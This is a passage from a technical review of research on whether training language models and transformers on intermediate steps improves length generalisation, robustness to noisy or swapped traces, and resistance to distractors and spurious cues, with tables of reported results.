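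The training with wrong values helped only when the repeated block had four layers instead of two. This training may mainly make success more reliable, because the best of several two-layer networks trained without wrong values still scored 99.98% on out-of-distribution graphs.

Altabaa and colleagues examined that network by changing one variable name or value at a time and measuring which parts responded. Take the equation $x_{91} + x_{88} + x_{55} = x_{30}$. In the first layer, separate groups of attention heads copy the three names on the left to the position of $x_{30}$. Heads in the second layer use each name to find the earlier equation that defines the variable, and copy its value. The rest of the layer adds the three values using a Fourier code like the one in Bai and colleagues' multiplication model, but with waves that repeat every 23, such as $\cos(2\pi a(x+y+z)/23)$. The first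 layer relies on relative distance and the second on names, so neither depends on how long the list of equations is. This explains well why the network works on graphs four times as large as those in training, but the analysis covers only sums.

It is less clear how much of the success comes from the step labels. Every intermediate value is also part of the answer, so the answer-only networks trained on the same values. The step loss only adds a requirement that each value appear by a particular repetition. The answer-only looped transformer also had a fixed number of repetitions, four in the best version. The 32-node example in the paper has nine levels, so four repetitions of a two-layer block were probably too few to solve such a graph level by level.

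Researchers could measure how much the step labels helped by training two networks on answers alone, one with discrete states and one without, and letting the number of repetitions in both grow with the depth of the graph. The study includes neither network. The discrete one might be hard to train, because rounding blocks the training signal from reaching earlier repetitions. Step labels avoid this problem because they let researchers start each repetition from the correct values. The labels may therefore have helped mainly by making the discrete design trainable.

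### Long proofs in logic

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained the same language models to judge whether logical statements are true, either by writing a proof and then a verdict or by giving the verdict alone. Both groups of models learned from the same problems. The dataset, PITA, contains over 23 million statements in propositional logic, written in the proof-checking language Lean. A statement counts as true if it holds whatever its variables stand for, so "if $p$, then $p$ or $q$" is true and "$p$ or $q$" is false. The researchers divided the statements into four families and, within each, trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer ones.

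They describe each family by its depth and breadth. Depth is the number of distinct states a proof passes through, including dead ends. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, ignoring variable names, so "$p$ implies $q$" and "$q$ implies $p$" count as one. Two families are broad and fairly shallow. One allows any connective, and the other allows only "implies". The narrowest family has the form "$p$ implies $q_1$ or $q_2$ or … or $q_n$", which is true only if $p$ is one of the $q$s. The deepest family is also narrow. It is based on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share one. In this family, each pigeon can use only some of the holes, and the proofs can be exponentially long.

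The table shows results on the longer problems for Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion parameters for the pigeonhole family and 32 billion for the others.

| Family | Accuracy, verdict only | Accuracy, with proofs | No verdict, with proofs | Balanced accuracy, verdict only | Balanced accuracy, with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any connective | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% | 79.7% | 87.9–88.9% |
| Only "implies" | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% | 59.1% | 66.6–69.6% |
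| Is $p$ on the list? | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% | 100.0% | 96.2–97.1% |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% | 90.5% | 33.8–59.4% |

Balanced accuracy gives true and false statements equal weight. For models trained on proofs it is a range, because the saved results do not record whether the statements these models gave no verdict on were true or false. Training on proofs helped on the two broad families of problems and hurt on the two narrow ones. Tong and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the pigeonhole problems, models trained on proofs trailed those trained without them by as much as 50 percentage points.

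The largest gain is inflated by a change in the balance of true and false statements between training and test. In the family with only "implies", always answering "true" would be correct for 99.0% of the training statements but only 14.3% of the longer test statements. The verdict-only model seems to have partly learned this shortcut, since it recognised 91% of the true statements but only 27% of the false ones. The model with proofs recognised 80% of the false statements for which it gave a verdict. This supports the view that written steps can reduce reliance on a shortcut, but weighting true and false statements equally shrinks the advantage from 42 points to between 7 and 11.

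The model with proofs did worse than the verdict-only model on pigeonhole problems partly because, in about half of the cases, it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a verdict. In one example, it reproduced the correct proof for several thousand tokens, then numbered a state 100 instead of 59 and never finished. Even when it did give a verdict, it was right only about 72% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the verdict-only model.

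The verdict-only model may also have had an easier task than the length of the proofs suggests. All 51,000 pigeonhole statements come from 36 arrangements of pigeons and holes, written with every possible placement of brackets. The brackets can change the length of the proof but not whether the statement is true. If the same arrangement occurs in both the training and test sets, a model can match it to the verdict learned in training without solving a longer problem. In the list family, a transformer can check whether $p$ is on a list in a single lookup, while the proof removes the brackets one pair at a time. The steps therefore impose a slow procedure on a problem that the network can solve at once, much as insertion-sort hints do for graph networks.

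### Learning from proofs and writing them

Another experiment with PITA separates the effect of learning from proofs from the effect of writing them at test time. Tong and colleagues made two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model they had already trained on proofs. They trained one further on verdicts alone and the other on proofs, with about the same amount of target text. On longer problems, the copy that still wrote proofs had a median accuracy of 82% on statements with any connective and 57% on those with only "implies". The copy that gave its verdict without a proof reached 69% and 30%.

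Most of the advantage on the broad families therefore seems to depend on writing the proof, which also gives the model more computation. Alternatively, the further training may have made the second copy forget what it had learned from proofs. Bai and colleagues' multiplication model kept the benefit of its steps when it answered directly, but they had removed the steps gradually.

Correct verdicts did not always follow from correct proofs either. Tong and colleagues replayed the proofs of one such model per family in Lean. Lean could replay the proof without errors for 84% of correct verdicts on statements with any connective, but for 39% on statements with only "implies". In the "implies" family, the model declared 37 of 100 statements true but validly proved only one of them. On longer problems, a model can keep the form of a proof and often reach the right verdict even after its steps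 have gone wrong.

### Why proofs might help with breadth and hurt with depth

Tong and colleagues studied a simpler task in which they could work out the effects of breadth and depth mathematically. Symbols lie on $B$ separate branches (the breadth), with $D$ symbols on each (the depth). A small transformer sees two symbols and must decide whether the first leads to the second. Related symbols are close together in training and further apart in the test. Unrelated symbols always come from different branches, so the transformer only has to decide whether the two symbols share a branch.

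The version with steps starts by listing all the other symbols on the second symbol's branch. Suppose one branch is A1, A2, A3, A4. For the training pair A1 and A2, the input is A1, A2, followed by A1, A3, A4. For the more distant pair A1 and A4, it is A1, A4, followed by A1, A2, A3. Both inputs contain A1 twice and the other three symbols once. The transformer has no positional encoding and gives all the symbols about equal attention, so it treats the two inputs the same way. If it solves every training pair, it will also solve every distant pair, however many branches there are.

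Without the list, the transformer learns which nearby symbols belong together, but this doesn't necessarily carry over to distant ones. Each extra branch also adds unrelated pairs, which push the transformer's scores towards "no". Accuracy on distant pairs therefore falls roughly in proportion to $1/B^2$, where $B$ is the number of branches, so doubling the branches cuts accuracy to about a quarter.

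Greater depth has the opposite effect because it makes the list longer. A related pair can be recognised only by one symbol occurring twice, which is harder to detect among 100 symbols than among 10. If $H$ is the transformer's width (the length of its hidden vectors), the greatest depth at which it still learns the training pairs grows in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$ with the list and to $H$ without it. Doubling this depth therefore requires four times the width with the list, but only twice the width without it.

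This explains how a list of steps can help with breadth and hurt with depth, but Tong and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism operates in the language models. Some of the pigeonhole failures clearly differ, since the small transformer always receives a complete and correct list and so cannot fail by leaving it unfinished. Its success with steps also comes from a set-up in which the distant pairs are barely new, because the list has the same length for every pair. When the researchers let the list stop as soon as the first symbol appeared, accuracy on distant pairs dropped substantially.

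### What a fixed vocabulary rules out

Kraus and colleagues ask which problems a transformer with written steps can learn to solve at every length. Their answer uses $\mathsf{TC}^0$, a class of problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The circuit may get wider as the input grows, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and each gate can check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on. These problems, which include parity, split into many parts that a machine can work on in parallel. Most computer scientists believe that two problems lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$: evaluating long formulas of "and", "or" and "not", and tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements.

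A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Earlier proofs showed that writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because with enough steps a transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can. But those proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that training on short examples will find weights that also work on long ones.

Kraus and colleagues study learning using C-RASP, a small formal language whose programs count and compare tokens. Earlier work proved that an idealised learner, trained on longer and longer examples, eventually generalises on any task C-RASP can express. In experiments, real transformers tend to fail on tasks it cannot express. Kraus and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no problem a C-RASP program can solve by writing out steps lies in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, if the set of tokens is fixed and the positional encoding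 is standard. Under this theory, written steps therefore do not extend the class of problems on which a transformer is sure to generalise to longer inputs.

The theorem predicts failure at some test lengths for problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, no matter how long the training examples are, but it doesn't specify how far beyond the training length the failures begin. A real network could still succeed at two or three times the training length, and all the experiments so far cover only a limited range of lengths.

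According to the theory, two operations don't extend reliably to longer inputs. The first is copying, because in a long text with many repeated stretches, a transformer can confuse the one it is copying with another. The second is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each.

For copying, they give every position in the input its own label, called a signpost token. The written steps can then refer to a position by its signpost. Longer inputs need more signposts, so the vocabulary has to grow. Training starts the sequence of signposts at a random point each time, so that the network learns all the signposts longer problems will use, even though it trains on short ones.

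When a value changes, the steps record both the old value and the new one. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the record contains $0 \to 1$, $1 \to 0$ and $0 \to 1$. There are two changes to 1 and only one back to 0, so the current value must be 1. The network can work this out by counting, without knowing which change came last. Kraus and colleagues prove that, with both remedies, the idealised learner can learn any computation in a way that generalises to longer inputs. The number of written tokens grows only in proportion to the computation's running time plus the length of the input.

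They tested these formats on small transformers with 25 million parameters, training on problems of up to 30 or 50 tokens and testing at up to twice that length. Parity shows how much the format of the steps matters. In their format, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd" and so on until it has written one more token than there are ones in the input. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes four tokens, and the last gives the correct answer, "odd". The model only has to compare two counts, without finding its place in the string. With this format it generalised well to twice the training length, while a model with a more conventional written solution failed. Parity lies within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so the format caused that failure, not the limit itself.

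Signposts also made models much better at evaluating longer formulas. On the rearrangement problem, they worked for problems up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved the results further. Kraus and colleagues report the best three of seven runs, chosen using problems that included longer ones, so these results show what is possible more than what is typical. All the models had step labels, so the experiment compares good steps with poor ones, not step supervision with training on answers.

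The same ideas helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters without further training. On formulas and rearrangements of 10 to 30 items, prompts with numbered positions generally gave better results than ordinary worked examples, especially at longer lengths. The models also predicted the final values of variables in a program more accurately when comments such as "1 -> 0" recorded each change, even though they had to answer without writing steps.

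The arithmetic graphs avoid both difficult operations, because each variable has a unique name and never changes its value. The models with written steps still failed beyond about 40 nodes, so avoiding these operations is evidently not enough if a model cannot do the arithmetic reliably.

### Continuing beyond the steps in training

Other proofs show that a network trained on a few steps can continue correctly for many more. They concern linear regression, where the task is to find the weights that relate a set of inputs to their outputs. Gradient descent updates its estimate $s_k$ of these weights by the rule

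$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \frac{\eta}{L} X\big(X^\top s_k - y\big).$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs of $L$ examples, $y$ holds their outputs, and $\eta$ is the step size. The step labels are the successive estimates.

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, compared a simplified one-layer transformer with and without intermediate steps. They proved that without the steps, the transformer can do no better than a single step of gradient descent. With 100 examples and 100 unknown weights, this leaves about half of the squared error on average. With the steps, it can recover the weights almost exactly, and they also proved that training on the labels finds this solution. They assume unlimited training data. The transformer with steps also runs many times instead of once, so the gap includes the effect of extra computation.

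Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, worked out how much training data such a model needs if it is to continue past the last step it was taught. They train on $M$ regression tasks with $D$ unknown weights, $L$ examples and $K$ steps each. When all these numbers except $K$ are large, the model learns the exact update rule if

$$\frac{M(K-1)}{D} > \max\left(1, \frac{D}{L}\right).$$

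It then matches gradient descent on new tasks for more than $K$ steps. With 100 unknown weights, 200 examples and 5 steps per task, this takes more than 25 tasks. With only 50 examples per task, this takes more than 50 tasks.

The left side counts $K-1$ steps because the first step always starts from zero and so can't show how the update depends on the current estimate. If every solution in the training data had only one step, no number of tasks would be enough. Once solutions have at least two steps, longer solutions and more tasks are interchangeable in this model, since both supply more examples of the update.

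If the training data fall short of the threshold, the model may do well on short runs and fail on long ones. Takanami and Pehlevan distinguish two ways in which this happens. Let $z_t$ be the error in one direction after $t$ steps, and let $c$ be the amount that enters from the examples at each step, already multiplied by $\eta$. If the model never corrects this error, then

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z_t = ct.$$

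If it has learned an update that magnifies the error by a factor $r > 1$, then

$$z_{t+1} = r z_t + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z_t = c\,\frac{r^t - 1}{r - 1}.$$

With $c = 0.01$, the first error reaches 1 after 100 steps. With $r = 1.1$, the second reaches about 1,378.

Adding step labels can make long runs worse before it makes them better. When each task has fewer examples than unknown weights, a model trained with few labels has an error that grows steadily, because it hardly uses its current estimate. With more labels, it uses the estimate wrongly, and the error grows exponentially. With still more, the error stays bounded, and eventually the model learns the exact rule. The proofs fix most of the transformer's weights in advance, but Takanami and Pehlevan also saw long runs get worse and then better with more labels in small transformers whose weights were all trained.

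They suggest this could explain why a language model in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* got worse and then better while training on long worked solutions. The similarity is loose, because that model's dip occurred during training on a fixed set of solutions, while theirs appears when they compare training sets of different sizes.

Gradient descent is an unusually favourable procedure to learn because each correct step works from the original examples and shrinks any earlier error that can be detected from them. In a running total, by contrast, an early error carries through to every later total. The transformer in Takanami and Pehlevan's analysis also sees only the examples and its current estimate, so its input stays the same length at every step.

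These features also explain why the result is compatible with the limit proved by Kraus and colleagues. The estimates are vectors of real numbers rather than tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model never has to copy long strings or search through its earlier steps. The result covers one well-behaved procedure, whereas the limit concerns every problem a transformer might be trained to solve.

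### What separates success from failure

Step labels help most on longer problems when late steps look like early ones. Altabaa and colleagues' discrete states ensure this by returning the network to a familiar set of values after every repetition. A model that writes its steps as text has to work with a context that grows with each step, which may be why such models usually solve problems only modestly longer than those they were trained on. The gain in length can be larger when each step contains everything the next one needs. On Atom-Task, where this is the case, a model trained on three-step problems solved most nine-step ones.

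The network also needs a way to find earlier results that works at any text length. Unique variable names and signposts provide one, and relative positions can too. In ORION, changing the positional encoding helped far more on longer problems than adding step labels did. Labels can specify which value to use next, but the network still has to retrieve that value reliably.

Errors must also stay under control, through rounding, training on wrong values or a procedure that corrects itself. Otherwise even a very accurate rule for each step eventually fails, and a long written solution may never reach an answer.

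Finally, the problem has to require intermediate steps. When a network can find the answer in one lookup, as with the lists in PITA, writing a proof only adds opportunities for mistakes. When the steps depend on one another, networks trained without step labels, such as looped transformers, can also solve problems somewhat longer than those in training. The networks that got near-perfect results on graphs four times as large as those in training had step labels, but they also had discrete states and a number of repetitions that grew with the size of the problem.

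## Do models trained on steps withstand noise?

Altabaa and colleagues deliberately put wrong values into their training data so that the network would learn to recompute them. Most wrong steps in training data are accidental, though, because people and language models make mistakes when they write solutions. If step labels help by supplying the right intermediate values, wrong labels should reduce the benefit. How much they reduce it depends on which step is wrong and whether later steps build on the mistake.

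### Errors that stay local and errors that spread

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, distinguish static noise, which is added after a solution is finished, from dynamic noise, which occurs during the calculation and carries into later steps. For example, a running total that starts at 3 and adds 4, 5 and 2 has the correct steps 7, 12 and 14. If the 7 is changed to an 8, the steps read 8, 12, 14 with static noise and 8, 13, 15 with dynamic noise.

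In one experiment, Pythia-410m, a small language model, was trained on 20,000 worked additions of numbers with up to ten digits. Random digits in the finished solutions were changed to create static noise. The model still learned to add perfectly when 70% of the digits in every solution were wrong, and failed only at 90%. This may be because the correct digit was still the most common one at 70%. If a changed digit is equally likely to become any of the nine others, the correct digit appears 30% of the time at that level and each wrong digit only about 8%, so a model that outputs the most likely digit will be right. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so the model cannot learn which one is correct. Models trained on answers alone tolerated much less noise, and their accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of examples that contained changed digits.

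Dynamic noise did more harm. The model failed at every task when more than half of the newly computed values were wrong, and it struggled to find the median of a list when about 30% were wrong. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model normally draws on several earlier steps at once, so one wrong step does little damage. With dynamic noise, every later step is consistent with the mistake, so the model has no correct later steps to learn from.

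This is plausible, but the comparison also changes other things, since dynamic noise makes the final answer wrong and can make solutions much longer. Dynamic noise is milder in one respect. In the dynamic example 8, 13, 15, only the 8 doesn't follow from the previous number, whereas in 8, 12, 14 neither the 8 nor the 12 does. A network that used only the previous step should therefore learn more easily from dynamic noise.

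### Wrong steps in longer problems and word problems

Liang and colleagues tested how static noise in the training steps affects performance on problems longer than those in training. They corrupted 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps in their Atom-Task training data by replacing or deleting two of each step's four parts: the operation, the string before it, the string after it and the operations still to come. After training on three-step problems, the model solved 90.5%, 91.7% and 90.7% of seven-step problems at the three noise levels, compared with 88.9% after training on clean steps. The differences are about as large as the variation between seeds, so the noise seems to have done no harm.

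Static noise also reduced accuracy only slightly on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. When Liang and colleagues corrupted one step in half of the training solutions, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 39.1% to 37.7% for Llama2-7B. Yao and colleagues changed or removed the results of calculations throughout the solutions but left the final answers correct. At the highest noise level, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 69.4% to 68.8%.

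These models could probably do the arithmetic before this training. Yao and colleagues measured 14.6% for Qwen2.5-3B without further training, while Liang and colleagues measured 64.4% for the same model on the same benchmark. Such a large difference must come from how they prompted the model or scored its answers. Part of what the training taught may therefore have been how to lay out a solution, which a model can learn even when the numbers in the steps are wrong.

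Errors that spread had a much larger effect on the same kind of problem. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, collected typical mistakes from a model's own solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing. They inserted one into a correct GSM8K solution and recalculated everything after it. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, on data with different shares of corrupted solutions. With clean data, it solved 43.6% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts. With every solution corrupted, the average across conditions was 13.8%, below the 22.0% that the model solved in a single attempt before this training. In some of these conditions, the steps were correct and only the final answer was wrong, so the spreading errors did not cause all of the drop.

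Misra and colleagues then trained each model further by reinforcement learning on the clean problems, rewarding correct answers. Average accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, close to the 60.7% of the model that had started from correct solutions. Reinforcement learning reached only 35.0% without worked examples beforehand, but 69.3% when the model first saw eight three-line examples with nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26.

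Misra and colleagues conclude that worked examples teach the form of a solution and reinforcement learning finds the reasoning. Eight examples with correct sums gave only 60.9%. There is no obvious reason why wrong sums should work better, so single results may vary a good deal by chance. But almost all the other small sets of three-line examples also beat the real solutions. The test problems came from the same source as the training problems, so these results do not show whether correct steps would have mattered out of distribution.

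### Wrong bridges and wrong answers

In a two-hop task, a model writes a bridge entity and then the final entity. For a share of the two-hop training problems, Yao and colleagues replaced one or both with random entities. Each cell shows accuracy first on new combinations of familiar facts, then on facts the model never had to combine in training.

| Share of problems with errors | Only the bridge wrong | Only the final entity wrong | Both wrong |
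|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53.3% / 51.3% | 99.0% / 97.8% | 55.4% / 53.7% |
| 10% | 29.7% / 29.5% | – | 29.8% / 27.1% |
| 20% | 10.6% / 7.5% | 95.1% / 77.6% | 11.5% / 8.4% |
| 40% | 1.8% / 0.3% | 86.6% / 49.1% | 2.1% / 0.3% |

Without noise, the model scored 100.0% and 99.4%. Almost all the damage from noise comes from errors in the bridge, which is the intermediate step. On facts never combined in training, making 5% of the bridges wrong did about as much harm as making 40% of the final entities (the answers) wrong. Generalisation fell by about half when 5% of the bridges were wrong, and nearly to zero at 20%. Training on steps therefore tolerates moderate noise only in the answer, though Yao and colleagues summarise their results without that restriction.

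The distinction between static and dynamic noise does not explain this, because a wrong bridge followed by the correct final entity is a static error. Repetition may matter more. Additions repeat the same few digit rules thousands of times, so random errors average out, but each fact in the two-hop data is the first step in only about seven problems. In one case Yao and colleagues traced, the model gave a wrong bridge it had seen in a single corrupted example, which began with the same entity and relation but had a different second relation.

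Memorised errors like these cannot be the whole explanation. The facts in the second test never appeared in a corrupted problem, and at 5% noise the model still recalled 99.4% of them when tested on one fact at a time. It may have learned to treat two-hop questions as a separate task instead of reusing the facts it had memorised.

### Traces from the wrong problem

Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem pose a harder challenge to step supervision. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before the path, the model writes a trace of A\*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. For a "swapped" training set, they paired each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze.

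They trained one pair of models on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have exactly one route between any two cells, and another on Searchformer-style mazes, which can contain loops. Kruskal and depth-first mazes also have only one route, while drunkard's-walk mazes have open areas and loops. Separately, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained language model, on Wilson mazes. The table shows the percentage of mazes for which each model found a valid path.

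| Model and training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| From scratch, Searchformer | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
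| From scratch, Searchformer | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Among the models trained from scratch, those trained on swapped traces matched or beat those trained on correct traces on almost every kind of maze, familiar or not. A second seed of the Searchformer models gave the same pattern. The swapped traces came from other mazes, so they cannot have ruled out any shortcut by supplying correct intermediate values. The large gain of the swapped-trace models over models trained without traces must have another source. It could be the extra computation while the model writes the trace, or general knowledge of the grid that it learns from predicting so many coordinates. Training on paths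 preceded by meaningless filler would help to separate the two.

Training on correct traces may even have hurt the models. Those models wrote malformed traces in about a third of their attempts, compared with 4% to 10% for the models trained on swapped traces. Many attempts reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a valid path. A model that depends on its trace can go wrong during a long search, as the models of Tong and colleagues did in long pigeonhole proofs, while a model that has learned to ignore its trace avoids this risk.

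Using a smaller training set, Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first, then rose again as the swapped share approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than meaning, and *Position* (2025), an essay by the same group, draws the same conclusion. Havrilla and Iyer had earlier deleted lines from every worked addition. Accuracy fell to about 60% with three quarters of the lines missing, but recovered to 91% with all of them missing. In both cases, a mixture of useful and useless steps was worse than a uniform format.

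The results for Qwen3-8B suggest the opposite, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent with the rest. The model trained on swapped traces did worse than the one trained on correct traces on all five kinds of maze, and worse than the one trained without traces on four. Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes, which were unfamiliar to the model, from 78.2% to 99.3%, a clear benefit of their content. However, the model trained without traces did best on drunkard's-walk mazes.

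### Where the content of the steps matters

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team that includes two of the same researchers, gives stronger evidence that content can matter. The team used iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems in which a program can check every step. They trained models with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations. Some models trained on correct solutions, some on solutions to other problems, and some on solutions with partly shuffled tokens.

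| Training solutions | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the models trained on swapped solutions had learned almost nothing that worked on longer problems. Even their 81.7% accuracy on familiar problems came mostly from short ones. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven.

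The two tasks differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. The answer to a maze is a path, so it contains a series of correct steps even when the trace before it is nonsense. In iGSM the answer is a single number, and the intermediate values appear only in the solution, which the researchers swapped. Without those values, the model has to do the whole calculation at once, which works only for short problems. The maze tests also changed the grid's layout but not its size, while the iGSM tests required more operations than any training problem.

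The shuffled solutions show that steps can be useful even when they are out of order. At 10% shuffling, none of the model's solutions passed the checker, yet it did as well as the model trained on correct solutions, even at 23 operations. Light shuffling leaves most of the intermediate values readable, so it is closer to static noise than to a meaningless trace. At 30%, accuracy fell by nearly half at 20 operations but barely changed on familiar problems, so testing only on familiar problems would have missed most of the damage.

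The model trained on correct solutions also sometimes reasoned incorrectly. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its right answers followed an invalid solution. More than half of these solutions contained no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

Language models also seem to learn more easily from some styles of solution than from others. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can work better than fine-tuning on correct solutions written by people, even when the model's solutions end in wrong answers. It attributes this to differences in the distribution of the text. A solution with a wrong answer may still contain many correct steps, so this result is weaker evidence against the importance of content than the swapped traces are.

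Together, these studies rule out the claim that step supervision works only because correct steps eliminate shortcuts. They leave open whether correct steps can eliminate a particular shortcut, because none of them planted a cue in the training data and then tested models on problems where it no longer predicted the answer. On iGSM, where the answer does not contain the steps, models trained on correct steps solved most of the 20-operation problems, while models trained without them solved almost none.

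### Irrelevant sentences

Noise in the question is a different problem, because a model can use the wrong information even if every step it was trained on was correct. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the GSM-DC benchmark to measure this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* A program generates a set of linked quantities, marks those needed for the answer and adds a chosen number of others as distractors. For example, a question about the number of meat markets on a campus might also describe its seafood shops. A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct.

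Yang and colleagues first tested existing language models on problems with up to five steps. On five-step problems, the accuracy of Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and that of GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. They describe the error rate as growing with a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of about 0.49 for Grok on these problems. But Grok's error rate rose only from 57% to 81%, whereas that exponent would make it nearly quadruple.

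They then trained Llama-3.2-1B on written solutions to problems with up to 15 steps, varying the distractors in the training problems. They also tried guided search, in which the model generates several continuations at each step and scores from a process reward model determine which ones to keep. The table shows accuracy on test problems with up to 15 steps and on those with 16 to 22. Where a cell has two figures, the second is with guided search.

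| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% → 36.4% | 13.2% → 15.8% |
| Light | 67.3% | 64.8% → 66.1% | 6.9% → 9.6% |
| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% → 70.1% | 7.2% → 13.5% |
| Hard | 82.3% | 78.0% → 79.5% | 18.6% → 24.2% |
| Mixed | 78.1% | 73.2% → 75.8% | 15.3% → 19.1% |

Training on correct steps did not by itself make the model robust to distractors. The model trained without distractors lost more than half of its accuracy when problems included them. Search guided by a process reward model recovered only half a percentage point of this loss on problems of familiar length, even though the reward model had been trained to recognise steps that use irrelevant information.

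Once a model had trained on some distractors, adding more to the test problems reduced its accuracy less. The model trained on light distractors scored 67.2% on problems with light distractors and 60.6% on those with hard ones, and the model trained on medium distractors scored 68.1% and 63.1%. Training on hard distractors gave the best results in every test. These models all learned from written steps, so the study cannot show whether models trained only on answers would have withstood distractors better or worse. Oddly, training on light distractors reduced accuracy on problems without any, from 82.0% to 67.3%. The training sets may have differed in other ways, or results may vary a lot between runs.

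Guided search helped more on longer problems, with gains of 2.6 to 6.3 points. Yang and colleagues call these problems out-of-distribution because they have more steps than the training problems, not because they have more distractors. Some of the gain may come from generating several candidates at each step. Comparing guided search with simple voting over the same number of attempts would show how much.

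A model can also learn to skip irrelevant quantities without working out what the question requires. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on solutions that calculate only the necessary quantities, and the models learned to do the same. But when the researchers changed only the quantity a problem asked for, the models still performed calculations that only the original question required. They seem to have used cues in the rest of the text to predict the question, a shortcut that correct and concise step labels did not remove.

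### Training problems unlike the test problems

Liang and colleagues also trained Llama2-7B on sets of problems unlike those in GSM8K. The table compares these sets with a random selection from the same collection of maths problems.

| Training | Llama2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 64.4% |
| Answers only, random problems | 8.2% | 19.4% |
| With steps, random problems | 39.1% | 79.2% |
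| With steps, different topics | 37.5% | 78.6% |
| With steps, different number of steps | 36.6% | 79.5% |
| With steps, different answer sizes | 38.7% | 79.1% |

No shift lowered either model's score by more than 2.6 points. Liang and colleagues see this as evidence that what the models learned from steps carries over to new kinds of problem. However, the shifts were mild, since even the least typical problems came from a collection closely related to GSM8K. Repeating the tests with answer-only training would not help much for Llama2-7B, which scores only 8.2% with that training and so has little room to fall. A fairer comparison would use a task that models can learn well from answers alone, and test whether training on steps reduces the drop in score when the problems shift.

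## Do labelled concepts and marked evidence remove spurious cues in images and text?

Few studies of step labels in algorithms and maths add a spurious cue to the training data and then break its link to the answer. Studies of images and text do this more often, because researchers can paste a bird onto a new background or rewrite a sentence so that a telltale word no longer predicts the answer. The step labels in these studies are either attributes a person can name, such as wing colour, or marks on the words that matter in a sentence.

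### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

In the arthritis model in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the first part predicted attributes, called concepts, and the second part graded arthritis from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues also trained such concept bottleneck models to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes. They compared three kinds of training. In independent training, the second part learns from the true attributes. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn at once from a weighted sum of their losses.

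The researchers planted a cue by cutting each bird out of its photo and pasting it onto a new background. During training, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, the researchers reassigned the backgrounds, so robins might appear on grass. The table compares error rates in this test with those of separate networks trained and tested on the original photos.

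| Training | Wrong species, original photos | Wrong species, changed backgrounds | Wrong attributes, original photos | Wrong attributes, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
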